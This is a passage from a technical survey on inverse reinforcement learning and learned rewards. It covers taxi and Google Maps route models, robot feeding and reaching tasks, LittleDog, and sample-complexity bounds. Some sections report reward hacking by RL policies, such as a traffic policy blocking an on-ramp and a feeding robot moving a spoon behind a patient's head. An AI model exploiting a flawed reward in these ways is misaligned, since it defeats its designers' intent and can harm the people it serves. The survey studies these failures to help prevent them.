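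TW-CRL, their method, learns a reward by ordinary regression. Each state in a successful attempt gets the label w(t), and each state in a failed attempt gets −w(t), where

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (exp(αt) − 1)/(exp(αT) − 1))^t,

t is the time step, T is the length of the attempt and α controls how strongly the labels concentrate at the end. With the published settings for TrapMaze, α = 2 and T = 300, the formula gives about 0.01 at step 295, 0.52 at step 297 and almost 1 from step 298. Li and colleagues describe the learned reward as dense, but its training labels are almost all close to zero. They amount to a nearly sparse state-only reward that marks where each attempt ended.

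After each round of learning, the agent tries the maze, and the method adds the agent's successes and failures to the data. Li and colleagues compared this with several IRL methods and with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that used no demonstrations. The table gives average returns over five runs in the first version of TrapMaze.

| Method | Goal in the demonstrated cell | Goal in any of 3 cells | Goal in any of 13 cells |
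|---|---|---|---|
| TW-CRL | 253.1 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| TD3 without demonstrations | 196.3 | 168.6 | 168.4 |
| AIRL | 160.2 | 74.3 | 57.6 |
| GAIL | 159.1 | 59.8 | 55.3 |
| maximum-entropy IRL | 129.7 | 73.2 | 49.8 |

(The first TD3 score is identical to that of another method in the paper, including its standard deviation, so it may be a copying error.)

TW-CRL lost only 13% of its score when the goal could appear in any of the 13 cells, while AIRL lost 64%. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned reward adapts successfully to unseen goals, but the learner kept updating the reward while it practised with the new goals, so the experiment does not test whether a fixed reward transfers. TW-CRL also received feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. AIRL and GAIL had only the original demonstrations to define success, all of which ended in the old cell. TD3's higher scores suggest that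 feedback about the new goals was more useful than demonstrations that pointed to the old one.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues examined sparse labels more directly by replacing w(t) with a constant, so that every state in a successful attempt was labeled 1 and every state in a failed one −1. The agent learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. The constant labels reward the whole route, including the early steps that successful and failed attempts share. Since both versions used the same network and the same kinds of data, concentrating the labels near the end of each attempt probably helped. The test did not include unfamiliar goals, so the benefit may be limited to learning in a familiar maze.

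### Which studies include all three arms

The table compares four of these studies, each of which used five runs.

| Study | Copied policy | Less constrained reward | Simpler reward | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | adversarial imitation | state–action | state-only | opening on the other side of the wall; two of four legs disabled |
| Peng and colleagues | none | state-only | state-only and smooth | whole maze mirrored |
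| Zhang and colleagues | behaviour cloning | none | state-only | moved or added walls; two legs disabled; legs twice as long |
| Li and colleagues | none | several, all still learning | nearly sparse labels, still learning | goal in any of 13 cells instead of 1 |

Of the four studies, only the one by Fu and colleagues includes all three experimental arms, though its copied policy did not come from behaviour cloning. Zhang and colleagues test behaviour cloning under the same two kinds of change, but they leave out the state–action reward.

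Most of these changes are also large enough that a copied policy is almost bound to fail, because the old route runs into a wall or the old gait relies on legs that no longer work. On the unmodified ant, GAIL's policy scored 1,358.7, about 25% more than the policy AIRL learned with a state-only reward. With two legs disabled, GAIL's policy could not move forward, and the policy trained on the state-only reward scored far higher. AIRL must overtake GAIL somewhere between these two conditions, and an experiment that shortened the legs a little at a time could find where.

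## Learned rewards that fail on retraining or in changed scenes

A reward that transfers badly to a disabled ant may already have been wrong for the healthy one. The retraining test checks for this by freezing the learned reward, training a new policy on it from random starting weights in the original environment, and scoring that policy under the true reward. Retraining is an easier test than transfer because the dynamics and the goal stay the same.

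A reward can fail this test even if the policy trained alongside it did well. While both are learning, the policy may find a state that the reward overvalues, and new feedback then lowers the reward there. By the end of training, the reward may also have stopped penalizing mistakes that the policy made early on, as can happen with AIRL. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported an early version of the test in half a page of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made the test their main subject in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that a method whose reward cannot train a new policy is really learning a policy, with the reward as a training aid.

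Nearly all the rewards in this section come from preferences or from regression on known reward values, not from demonstrations. A preference learner receives pairs of recorded trajectories, A and B, with a label for the better one, and fits the reward to

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

where R(A) is the total reward along A. It only has to rank the recordings. IRL has to explain why the demonstrator chose its behaviour over everything else it could have done, and this affects which of the failures below carry over.

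### Better policies from worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues generated preferences from known true rewards, so they could score every policy. On Half-Cheetah, they collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. More training between rounds improved the original policies but made the new ones worse.

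The likely cause, which McKinney and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is the mix of recordings. With 8 million training steps, almost all the recorded segments had high true reward, while with 1 million they covered a much wider range. A new policy starts out behaving badly, and the 8-million-step data contain few comparisons of such behavior. On a 10 by 10 grid, they found that longer training moved the learned reward further from the true one but did not harm retraining.

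The learned reward for Half-Cheetah was unusable even though the true reward is nearly linear (forward speed minus a penalty for effort). The learner was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. A linear learned reward might have generalised correctly from good behaviour to bad, but the experiment did not include one.

Their other main test used a 20 by 20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The learned reward depended only on the state, as the true one did. Across 20 seeds, some retrained policies did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original policies had seldom visited the outer room, and the network sometimes gave cells there a higher reward than any cell in the inner room. Making the reward depend only on the state cannot prevent this error.

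Averaging five reward networks did prevent this failure, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. If five networks make independent errors of similar size, their average has an error about 45% as large, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the true one. The average has five times as many parameters as a single network, so it is simpler only in being flatter where data are scarce, like a reward smoothed by a bottleneck. McKinney and colleagues did not compare smaller networks or stronger penalties.

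### Penalizing changes to a human-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to learn a correction g(s, a, s') to a flawed reward written by a person. In its traffic task, the written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and the policy that maximizes it blocks the on-ramp so that nobody can merge.

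Besides fitting the preferences, the method penalizes the squared total correction along some trajectories. The penalty applies to both trajectories in a pair if the written reward already ranks them correctly, but only to the preferred one if it ranks them wrongly. In the second case, the learner therefore tends to lower the other trajectory's reward instead of raising the preferred one's. The penalties fade over successive rounds. Because they apply to totals, corrections of +5 and −5 on the same trajectory nearly cancel, which makes the constraint much weaker than requiring most individual corrections to be zero.

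Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, with three seeds each. All three rewards produced near-optimal policies. With much longer training, performance held steady in traffic control and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually got worse in insulin dosing. They recommend training a new policy for as many steps as they used during the repair. That is sensible, but it means the insulin reward is reliable only with a particular amount of training.

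The penalties improved the policies during the repair, and removing both lowered performance and made it less stable in every environment. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't report retraining on rewards repaired without the penalties, so these rewards could also have survived because of the written reward or the choice of comparisons. In a gridworld about watering tomatoes, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance when it started from a random reward, so keeping the correction small is useful only if the starting reward is informative.

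### Accurate rankings and bad policies

A learned reward can rank nearly all recorded behaviour correctly and still produce a useless policy. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using a simulated arm that reaches for a target and two robots that assist a patient. They recorded 324 trajectories per task, ranging from expert behaviour to fully random actions, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They then fitted a reward network and trained policies on it for a million steps, with three seeds.

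| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so poor optimization does not explain the failures.

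In the feeding task, the learned reward was x, the spoon's position along the line through the mouth, with x = 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of the face. The relevant part of the true reward was −|x|, which equals x in front of the face, so the two rewards matched in almost every recording. Behind the head, at x = 0.2, the true reward is −0.2 and the learned reward is 0.2. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

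The reaching arm folded up and spun because high speed had a slight accidental correlation with reward in the recordings. Removing inputs that the true reward ignores, such as joint speeds, improved performance drastically, but Tien and colleagues knew the true reward when they chose what to remove. This step did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position is a legitimate input. Hiding information about the food, which the true reward uses, cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. In the scratching task, the remedy was to add an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched correctly.

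Tien and colleagues also varied the size of the network. They measured the learned reward's distance from the true reward with EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and potential shaping.

| Hidden layers | Distance on recorded behaviour | Distance on behaviour during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on the recordings but further from it on the states that mattered when a policy optimized the learned reward. This supports smaller models, though the policies' results were mixed. Larger networks did worse with only 780 comparisons. With all 52,326, performance on feeding rose steadily with network size, while performance on reaching rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. Training for all the networks used weight decay, a penalty on large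 weights, and stopped when validation error stopped improving, but these ordinary forms of regularization did not prevent the failures.

A simple true reward seemed to help on Half-Cheetah, where forward speed is the main component and was one of the inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored a poor policy above the expert, but with 52,326 it ranked the expert well ahead. The learned rewards that failed for McKinney and colleagues on the same robot came from recordings of mostly good behaviour. The recordings here ranged from random to expert, and this wider range is a plausible reason for the difference.

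### A goal that disappears

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the clearest example of a wrong reward that fits the training data. In its gridworld, a coin flip places a goal in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 when it covers the goal. The researchers trained a network on an expert's transitions to predict the true reward for each step from the images before and after it.

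The true rule needs both images to check that the agent now covers a goal that was visible before, but the network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues suspected that it had learned a shorter rule, which gives 1 if no goal is visible and 0 otherwise. The two rules give the same rewards in training because a goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

They tested this by editing images by hand. When they deleted the goal, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two, the output was close to 0. With many goals, the output was strongly negative.

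Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in a new scene with goals in both corners. The learned reward's values were badly wrong there, but its policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. This is probably because the agent covers a goal when it reaches it, which leaves fewer goals visible, so reaching a goal still scored higher than wandering. They expect a catastrophic failure in a hypothetical scene where touching some object removes all the goals. The learned reward would send the agent to that object, and the true return would be zero.

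A similar shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the score display changes at the same moment as the reward. The learned reward network responded mostly to the display. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier, but the return of the policy trained on it fell only from 712 to 540. The return of a policy trained on the true reward fell more, from 1,746 to 934. Knowing that a learned reward relies on an accidental cue is therefore not enough to predict how well it will transfer.

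### When the simplest rule is an accident

With a simplicity prior, the learner chooses the simplest rule that fits, which in these examples is often the wrong one. The rule "no goal is visible" needs one image instead of two. The signed distance x is linear and smooth, while −|x| has a kink at the mouth. If the learner has x as a feature but not |x|, a linear reward cannot express the correct rule. If it has both, each rule needs one weight of the same size, so an L1 penalty does not favour either.

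Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six gridworld tasks around cues like these. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent stopping at the goal, so "the water is calm" is a simple rule that fits them well. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place or the key is usually yellow, with exceptions in about a tenth of the training scenes. At test time, the goal can be elsewhere and the key can be any colour.

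Standard preference learning often rewarded the cue. On a task where the agent crosses lava to reach a goal that moves at test time, standard preference learning had an average return of 3.5 over five seeds, compared with 7.2 for a method that asked for the most informative comparisons. The gain was much smaller for fetching keys (10.6 to 11.5), and both methods did badly at finding the right door. Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. The improvement came from better data and a model of uncertainty, without a stronger preference for simple rewards.

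### Which failures carry over to demonstrations

IRL can rule out some accidental cues that mislead a preference learner, because the inferred reward must make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. The table assumes a learner that plans exactly in the training environment.

| Intended reward | Accidental reward | Would demonstrations rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| spoon near the mouth | spoon as far forward as possible | yes: the demonstrator would continue past the mouth |
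| agent at the goal | calm water | yes: the demonstrator would never leave the start |
| agent covers a goal | no goal visible | no: covering the goal is the only way to hide it |
| agent at the goal | agent in the goal's usual cell | only if some demonstrations have the goal elsewhere |

Exact IRL thus already includes a form of the retraining test, and learned rewards fail on retraining in an unchanged environment mainly when the method plans approximately, as AIRL with neural networks does. Such methods do not always fail. McKinney and colleagues note that new policies matched the expert in the retraining tests of *f-IRL*.

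Failures in changed scenes also apply fully to IRL, since no demonstration in the original scene can distinguish a covered goal from a deleted one. The problem may be worse for IRL than for preference learning, because demonstrations usually lack the bad trajectories that expose a false cue in preference data.

One way to detect such cues is to compare demonstrators. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) studies IRL from several experts who share a task but have their own preferences. Pooling their demonstrations can make one expert's habit look like part of the goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues therefore add a penalty that favours rewards whose relation to expert behaviour is the same for every expert, and they report better policies when the dynamics change. The penalty can rule out a simple cue that holds for only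 one expert, but not a cue that all the experts share, such as the disappearing goal.

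## Evidence from real roads and physical robots

Researchers don't have access to a real demonstrator's true reward. Those who study drivers instead check whether an inferred reward predicts the routes people take, and those who build robots check whether the robot finishes its task. The largest field studies are of road navigation, where the destination changes from trip to trip but the roads stay the same.

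### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, collected over 12 weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. In its model of the Pittsburgh road network, the states are over 300,000 road segments, and the actions are 900,000 possible moves from one segment to the next. The reward is a weighted sum of 22 features, which count the turns of each kind and the miles on each class of road. Ziebart and colleagues assume that the weights do not depend on the destination, so they fit one set to all the trips.

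They trained on 20% of the trips and tested on the other 7,403. Each method received the start and destination of a trip and had to predict the route.

| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Routes at least 90% the same |
|---|---|---|
| fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| action-based IRL | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

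Maximum-margin planning searches for weights that score the driver's route higher than every alternative by a margin. The action-based method applies the exponential rule to ordinary optimal values at each junction. All three inferred rewards are linear, so the differences between them come from how each method handles imperfect choices. The comparison does not show whether a more complicated reward would have done better.

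In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used the same taxi data to add a comparison with a method that copies the drivers' turns directly. This method, a Markov model, looks up what drivers did at an intersection in similar circumstances and repeats the most common turn, so it is a cloned policy stored as a lookup table. This time they trained on 80% of the trips. The results table gives the best score among several versions of the Markov model.

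| Method | Correct turns | Routes at least 90% the same |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 86.2% | 30.1% |
| fastest route | not tested | 44.0% |
| inferred reward | 93.2% | 61.0% |

The fastest-route planner learned nothing from the drivers, yet it matched 14 percentage points more routes than copying their turns did. Nearly half of the inferred reward's 31-point lead over copying could therefore be achieved with only a map and a planner. The other 17 points came from learning the drivers' preferences, with help from data on traffic and the time of day.

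The Markov models were weak baselines because they used no road features and had no data for predicting turns at intersections without recorded trips. A cloned policy given the features of nearby roads and the direction of the destination might have closed part of the gap.

The winning reward was also complex, with a separate weight for every road segment in addition to the road features. These weights covered whatever the features missed, and a squared penalty kept them small. The inferred reward matched 61% of routes, up from 53% in the earlier paper, but the share of trips used for training had also quadrupled and the traffic data were new, so it is unclear how much the extra weights contributed.

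### One reward for every destination

Ziebart and colleagues also gave the Markov model each trip's destination. They divided the map into a grid of cells and counted turns separately for each destination cell. The model predicted 85.8% of turns correctly with one cell for the whole map, 73.1% with a 100 by 100 grid, and 59.3% with a 2,000 by 2,000 grid. Smaller cells specify the destination more exactly but leave fewer matching trips on which to base each prediction.

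*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares rewards and policies by counting their parameters. With S states and A actions in each state, a reward table has SA entries. The same table serves every destination, because a new destination changes only where the trip ends and rewards stop accumulating. A policy table needs SA entries for each destination, because the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. With S possible destinations, that makes S²A entries.

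A town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each would need 3,000 reward entries but 3 million policy entries. Google's worldwide road graph has 200 million segments and about 360 million moves between them, so a policy table would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries.

The reward also suits a routing service better than a learned policy would. Google can calculate the reward once for every move, store the results and use a fast graph search to find the best route for each request. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route. The Google researchers therefore avoided learning a policy, so their study has no cloned policy to compare with the inferred rewards.

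The parameter count is a reason to learn rewards rather than policies, but not a reason to prefer simple rewards to complicated ones, because even an unconstrained reward has only SA entries. The comparison also applies only to tables. A neural network that takes the destination as an input can have far fewer than S²A parameters, although it has to approximate what the planner calculates exactly.

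### Three reward models for Google Maps

The demonstrations were trips by people using the app's navigation, so the app had presumably suggested many of the routes. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, the researchers trained on 110 million routes and held out 10 million. The training and test trips came from the same two weeks and the same roads, and differed only in date.

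One of the three reward models is linear in road features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit. Another is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 18 units. The third has a separate L1-penalized parameter for every edge of the graph, meaning every move from one road segment to the next. Each region of the world has its own reward, and the parameter counts below are worldwide totals. Together with the network's size, these totals imply only about 20 weights per region for the linear reward.

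The researchers compared the models in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Cologne and Manila. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Car routes averaged about 100 road segments. Two-wheelers are vehicles such as mopeds and scooters.

| Reward | Parameters | Car routes matched | Two-wheeler routes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicted travel time | none learned | 0.403 | 0.451 |
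| hand-tuned costs | none learned | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| linear | 3,900 | 0.455 | 0.494 |
| neural network | 144,000 | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| one per edge, L1 penalty | 360 million | 0.493 | 0.541 |
| network plus one per edge | 360 million | 0.503 | 0.556 |

The most accurate reward had the most parameters. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network raised accuracy for cars by less than one percentage point, while giving every edge its own parameter raised it by almost four. A neural network can combine features in more ways than a linear reward can, but it still has to give two roads with identical features the same reward. An edge's own parameter can reflect facts about that road that no feature describes.

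The choice of inference algorithm mattered much less. All the learned scores in the table come from the researchers' own method, receding horizon inverse planning, which models a driver as soft-optimal for the first few moves and strictly optimal after that. With the combined reward, it matched 50.3% of car routes, versus 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers describe their lead over the next-best methods as statistically significant, although the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

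They then trained the combined reward on the whole world, which took 1.4 years of GPU time. The reward matched 49.6% of car routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned costs, a relative improvement of about 16%. The abstract reports a 16–24% improvement "at a global scale", but the 24% figure comes from two-wheelers in the test areas, because worldwide two-wheeler data were unavailable.

The ranking changes when the rewards are used to estimate how likely a driver is to take each route, rather than to recommend one. In the test areas, the per-edge reward on its own gave the drivers' actual routes an average log-probability of −26.7, far worse than the linear reward's −3.9. It often put the driver's route first, but was presumably much too confident when it was wrong. Adding the neural network brought the figure to −2.9, the best of the four.

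### The gate in Nottingham

The map wrongly marked one road in Nottingham as private property because of a gate that never closes. The resulting penalty favoured a long, narrow detour. The per-edge model learned a large positive correction for the gated segment, which made the direct route the best one again. In Spokane, where the map wrongly marked a road as drivable, the model learned a large negative correction for a segment with flexible posts. The researchers chose these examples by looking for the largest corrections, so typical corrections are smaller and may be harder to explain.

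All the models started from the hand-tuned costs, and the per-edge parameters started at zero. The L1 penalty therefore pushed the corrections to those costs, rather than the rewards themselves, towards zero. A road kept its hand-tuned cost unless the recorded trips provided enough evidence to change it. The penalty is equivalent to a Laplace prior that assumes the existing costs are right almost everywhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made a similar assumption when they penalized changes to a human-written reward.

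The finished reward is simple only in the sense that the penalty discourages departures from a rule that people had already written. It has many parameters, and it is not sparse, because nearly every road takes time to drive and so has a cost. Most of the knowledge that makes such a reward reasonable on a quiet road comes from the hand-tuned costs.

The penalty had a weight of 10⁻⁷, and its contribution is unknown because the researchers report no per-edge model without it. The training routes contained about 11 billion moves, an average of about 30 per parameter, which is enough to correct the parameters for many busy roads. A parameter would have stayed at zero even without the penalty if neither the drivers nor the model's predicted routes used its road.

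The correction in Nottingham compensates for an error in the map and doesn't reflect whether drivers like gates. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors and unavailable alternatives in this way. The learned reward may then fail when somebody fixes the map. Suppose the private-property label adds a 10-minute penalty to a road that takes one minute to drive, and the learned correction subtracts those 10 minutes. If an editor deletes the label but the correction remains, the road's travel time becomes minus nine minutes in the model, and a planner will send drivers out of their way to use it.

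A reward that absorbs the training dynamics fails in the same way. Here the failure comes from the parameters that improved accuracy the most, and tests on the same two weeks of traffic could not reveal it.

### Rewards in another city

The per-edge model's corrections apply only to particular roads, so in a new city it would have only its hand-tuned reward. A reward based on road features would still apply there.

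When the Google researchers tested their regional rewards in other regions, accuracy dropped. They must have tested the feature-based rewards, since the per-edge parameters exist only where the model trained. The researchers attribute the drop to local preferences. Differences in the data are another possible cause, because a label such as "unpaved" may describe a good gravel road in one country and an impassable track in another. The researchers rejected training in a small area and using the result worldwide, partly because of this drop.

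The test did not include a cloned policy, so it does not show whether one would have lost more. But it is evidence against the idea that a reward made from general features, such as distance and road type, automatically works everywhere.

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) compares an adversarial IRL method with behaviour cloning and GAIL. It reports that the method's improvement in prediction held with limited training data and for destinations absent from training. A new destination is a change of goal, a case where a reward has its largest advantage according to the S²A argument. But the reward was a neural network that depended on context, so the result supports learning a reward more than it supports keeping the reward simple.

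Tran and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and concluded that evidence remains limited on both transfer between road networks and the effects of actual interventions. They grade accuracy on held-out trips as support only for claims about the same population, the same network and the actions in the data. The Pittsburgh tests and the main Google tests measured this kind of accuracy. A reward that reproduces today's routes may still lead to wrong predictions about the effects of a toll or a closed road.

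A road closure can also slow nearby streets by diverting thousands of cars onto them, and a planner that uses the old travel times will then predict too much traffic there. Tran and colleagues point out that a forecast in this case needs a model of congestion as well as a reward. A cloned policy has the same problem, and it cannot respond to new travel times unless they are among its inputs.

Transport researchers use a recursive logit model, which treats a route as a series of choices between connected roads. Under certain assumptions, it uses the same equations as maximum-entropy IRL. They have their own reasons for keeping the reward simple, since a linear reward lets them calculate how much money a traveller would pay to save an hour. Tran and colleagues propose keeping such trade-offs explicit and using machine learning for context and differences between travellers. They would also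 model the available roads, data errors and congestion separately from the reward, which in Nottingham would mean correcting the gate in the map.

### A four-legged robot on a harder board

Robots can be field-tested in places that are new to them. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught LittleDog, a small four-legged robot, to cross boards covered in irregular obstacles. Even an expert finds it hard to specify every foothold for a whole crossing, so the researchers collected advice at two levels. The expert drew one path for the robot's body and marked a better foothold whenever the robot stepped somewhere bad.

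The learner treats a marked foothold as having a higher reward than every other spot the foot could have reached, and the path as having a higher total reward than any other route. Both kinds of advice constrain the same weights, because the reward for a body position is the average reward of the ground around where the feet would normally go. The learner then chooses the weights with the smallest squared size that satisfy these comparisons by a margin, with some allowance for mistakes in the advice.

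The reward is linear in 25 features, and a later account, *The Stanford LittleDog* (Kolter and Ng, 2010), lists them. Twenty describe the roughness, slope and relative height of the ground in squares of four sizes around the foot. The others include the risk of a collision and the size of the triangle formed by the three feet that stay on the ground.

All the training advice came from one fairly easy board, with obstacles up to 8 cm high. The advice was a single path and 20 footholds, and took about 10 minutes to collect. The test board had obstacles up to 11.7 cm high. The table gives crossing times in seconds.

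| Advice used | Training board | Test board |
|---|---|---|
| path and footholds | 31.03 | 35.25 |
| footholds only | 33.46 | 45.70 |
| path only | fell | fell |
| none | 40.25 | fell |

(The later account prints different times in two places. Both duplicate other entries in the table, so they are probably copying errors.)

Every version could plan with the shape of the new board, but this was not enough. Without learned weights, the robot crossed the easy board but fell on the hard one. Kolter and colleagues had also spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, but none of their attempts did significantly better than the controller learned from 10 minutes of advice.

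The experiment varied the amount and type of advice but not the complexity of the reward, and it did not include a cloned policy. The version given only foothold advice comes close to one, because its learner fits a score that ranks the expert's foothold above the alternatives without accounting for later steps, much as a classifier would. This version crossed the harder board, but by a very roundabout route. The path demonstration removed the detour because it showed which parts of a board to avoid altogether.

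Kathy Ge outlines a similar design for parking in lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng. The learner infers weights for curvature, smoothness, distance to obstacles and alignment from driving in one car park, then uses a map of another car park to plan a path there. It infers different weights from neat driving, sloppy driving and driving that tolerates reversing. The slides contain no scores and no comparison with copying the demonstrations.

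LittleDog also faced official tests on boards that its developers had not practised on beforehand, although the board types were familiar and each team could make a few trial runs. In the second phase of the programme, it crossed every type of terrain in at least two of three attempts and had the highest average speed of the six teams. In the third phase, it completed all three attempts on each of the standard terrains.

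Kolter and Ng used the learned reward throughout these tests, but it was only one part of the system. A motion-capture system tracked the robot, scans supplied the exact shape of each board, and recovery routines replanned within a fraction of a second after a slip. By the third phase, hand-written rules also selected walking, trotting or special manoeuvres based on a terrain-type label. The official results are good evidence that a reward with 25 weights can work on unfamiliar ground as part of a well-engineered system, but they do not show how much the small number of weights contributed compared with the features, the scans and the constant replanning.

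## Whether a simple reward takes less data to learn than a policy

Learning the 25 reward weights for the LittleDog robot took only about 10 minutes of advice. This is what one would expect from the statistical argument for simple rewards, which is that a learner needs less data to choose among fewer candidates. The argument does not depend on replanning in a new environment, so it could be a reason to learn a simple reward even where a perfect copy of the demonstrator would do just as well.

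### Counting rewards and policies

Swamy and colleagues call this benefit of IRL "policy-space structuring". The learner considers only policies that are optimal, or nearly so, for some reward in a small class.

In an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, a deterministic policy picks one of four actions in every state, so there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰². If the reward has 10 features, each of which the demonstrator either values or ignores, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rewards. If each reward has a single optimal policy, at most 1,024 of the policies are optimal for one of these rewards.

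The data needed grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A candidate that errs in more than a share ε of the demonstrator's states has a probability of at most exp(−εn) of matching n independently sampled actions. With N candidates, the learner can therefore be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that any candidate matching all the data errs in at most a share ε of states once

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

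For an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, this gives about 100 observed actions for the 1,024 rewards and about 13,900 for the full set of policies. The larger figure overstates the data needed. If the demonstrator visits all states equally often, a learner that just memorizes actions will have seen 90% of the states after about 2,300 observations, which is still about 23 times the figure for the rewards.

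Much of this advantage comes from representing the policy as a table, which was also the basis for the parameter count in the Google Maps study. A policy that scores actions using 10 features, each with a weight of 0 or 1, also has only 1,024 possible settings.

Ties between actions also make the count wrong, because a reward with ties can have many optimal policies. The 1,024 rewards include the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, so limiting the learner to these rewards rules out no policies unless it assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator.

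Learning a reward from a small class takes fewer demonstrations, but it can take a lot of practice in the environment, since the learner still has to find good policies for the rewards it considers. Swamy and colleagues prove that standard IRL algorithms can need a number of interactions that grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the task's length, which is about a trillion for 4 actions and 20 steps. Starting practice from states the demonstrator visited makes the number manageable, but in the worst case the error then grows with the square of the task's length, as it does in behaviour cloning.

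### Demonstrators with several good options

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study questions that may have many equally correct answers. Their learner sees one correct answer to each question, given by a demonstrator. If two of the four actions are correct in each of the 1,000 states, a single reward has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic optimal policies, and a demonstrator can also mix the correct actions in any proportion. A learner that fits the demonstrator's probabilities has to learn these proportions, even though they don't affect the reward.

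Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood fitting can fail in this setting even when the reward class is small. Their own method comes within ε of an optimal demonstrator after a number of demonstrations proportional to log|R|/ε, where |R| is the number of rewards in the class. This bound does not depend on the number of correct answers.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on using a learned verifier to choose among a policy's proposed actions, relies on a similar result by Setlur and colleagues. It reports that when experts solve the same problem in varied ways, the shortfall from imitation shrinks no faster than 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, while the shortfall with a verifier shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times more data would cut the first shortfall by a factor of at most 10 and the second by a factor of 100.

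Joshi and colleagues also show that, when demonstrators are optimal, a small reward class is a weaker assumption than a small policy class. Replacing each policy in a class with a reward function that assigns 1 to each answer the policy might give and 0 to the others produces a reward class that is no larger. These are the rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, and an agent that replans with one of them repeats the demonstrator's actions. A reward class can therefore be small enough to learn from little data and still contain only rewards that transfer no better than a copied policy.

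### Rates for linear rewards

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) replace counting with a bound based on the number of reward features, d. Like Zeng and colleagues, they look for the reward under which the demonstrations are closest to soft-optimal.

In the most favourable case, the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward in the class. The KL divergence between the demonstrator's and the learner's trajectory distributions then shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank as 1/√n, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this case.

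The result needs several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and both the features and the weights are bounded.
- The learner can compute soft-optimal policies, which requires the dynamics or a lot of practice.
- Every change in the weights changes the soft-optimal behaviour in the training environment.
- The number of demonstrations exceeds a threshold, which is higher when some weights have little effect on behaviour.

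If the demonstrator does not fit the reward class exactly, the bound still applies but gains a term for the mismatch, which more data cannot remove. Random dynamics can raise the number of demonstrations needed, because chance affects how much of each feature a demonstrator collects.

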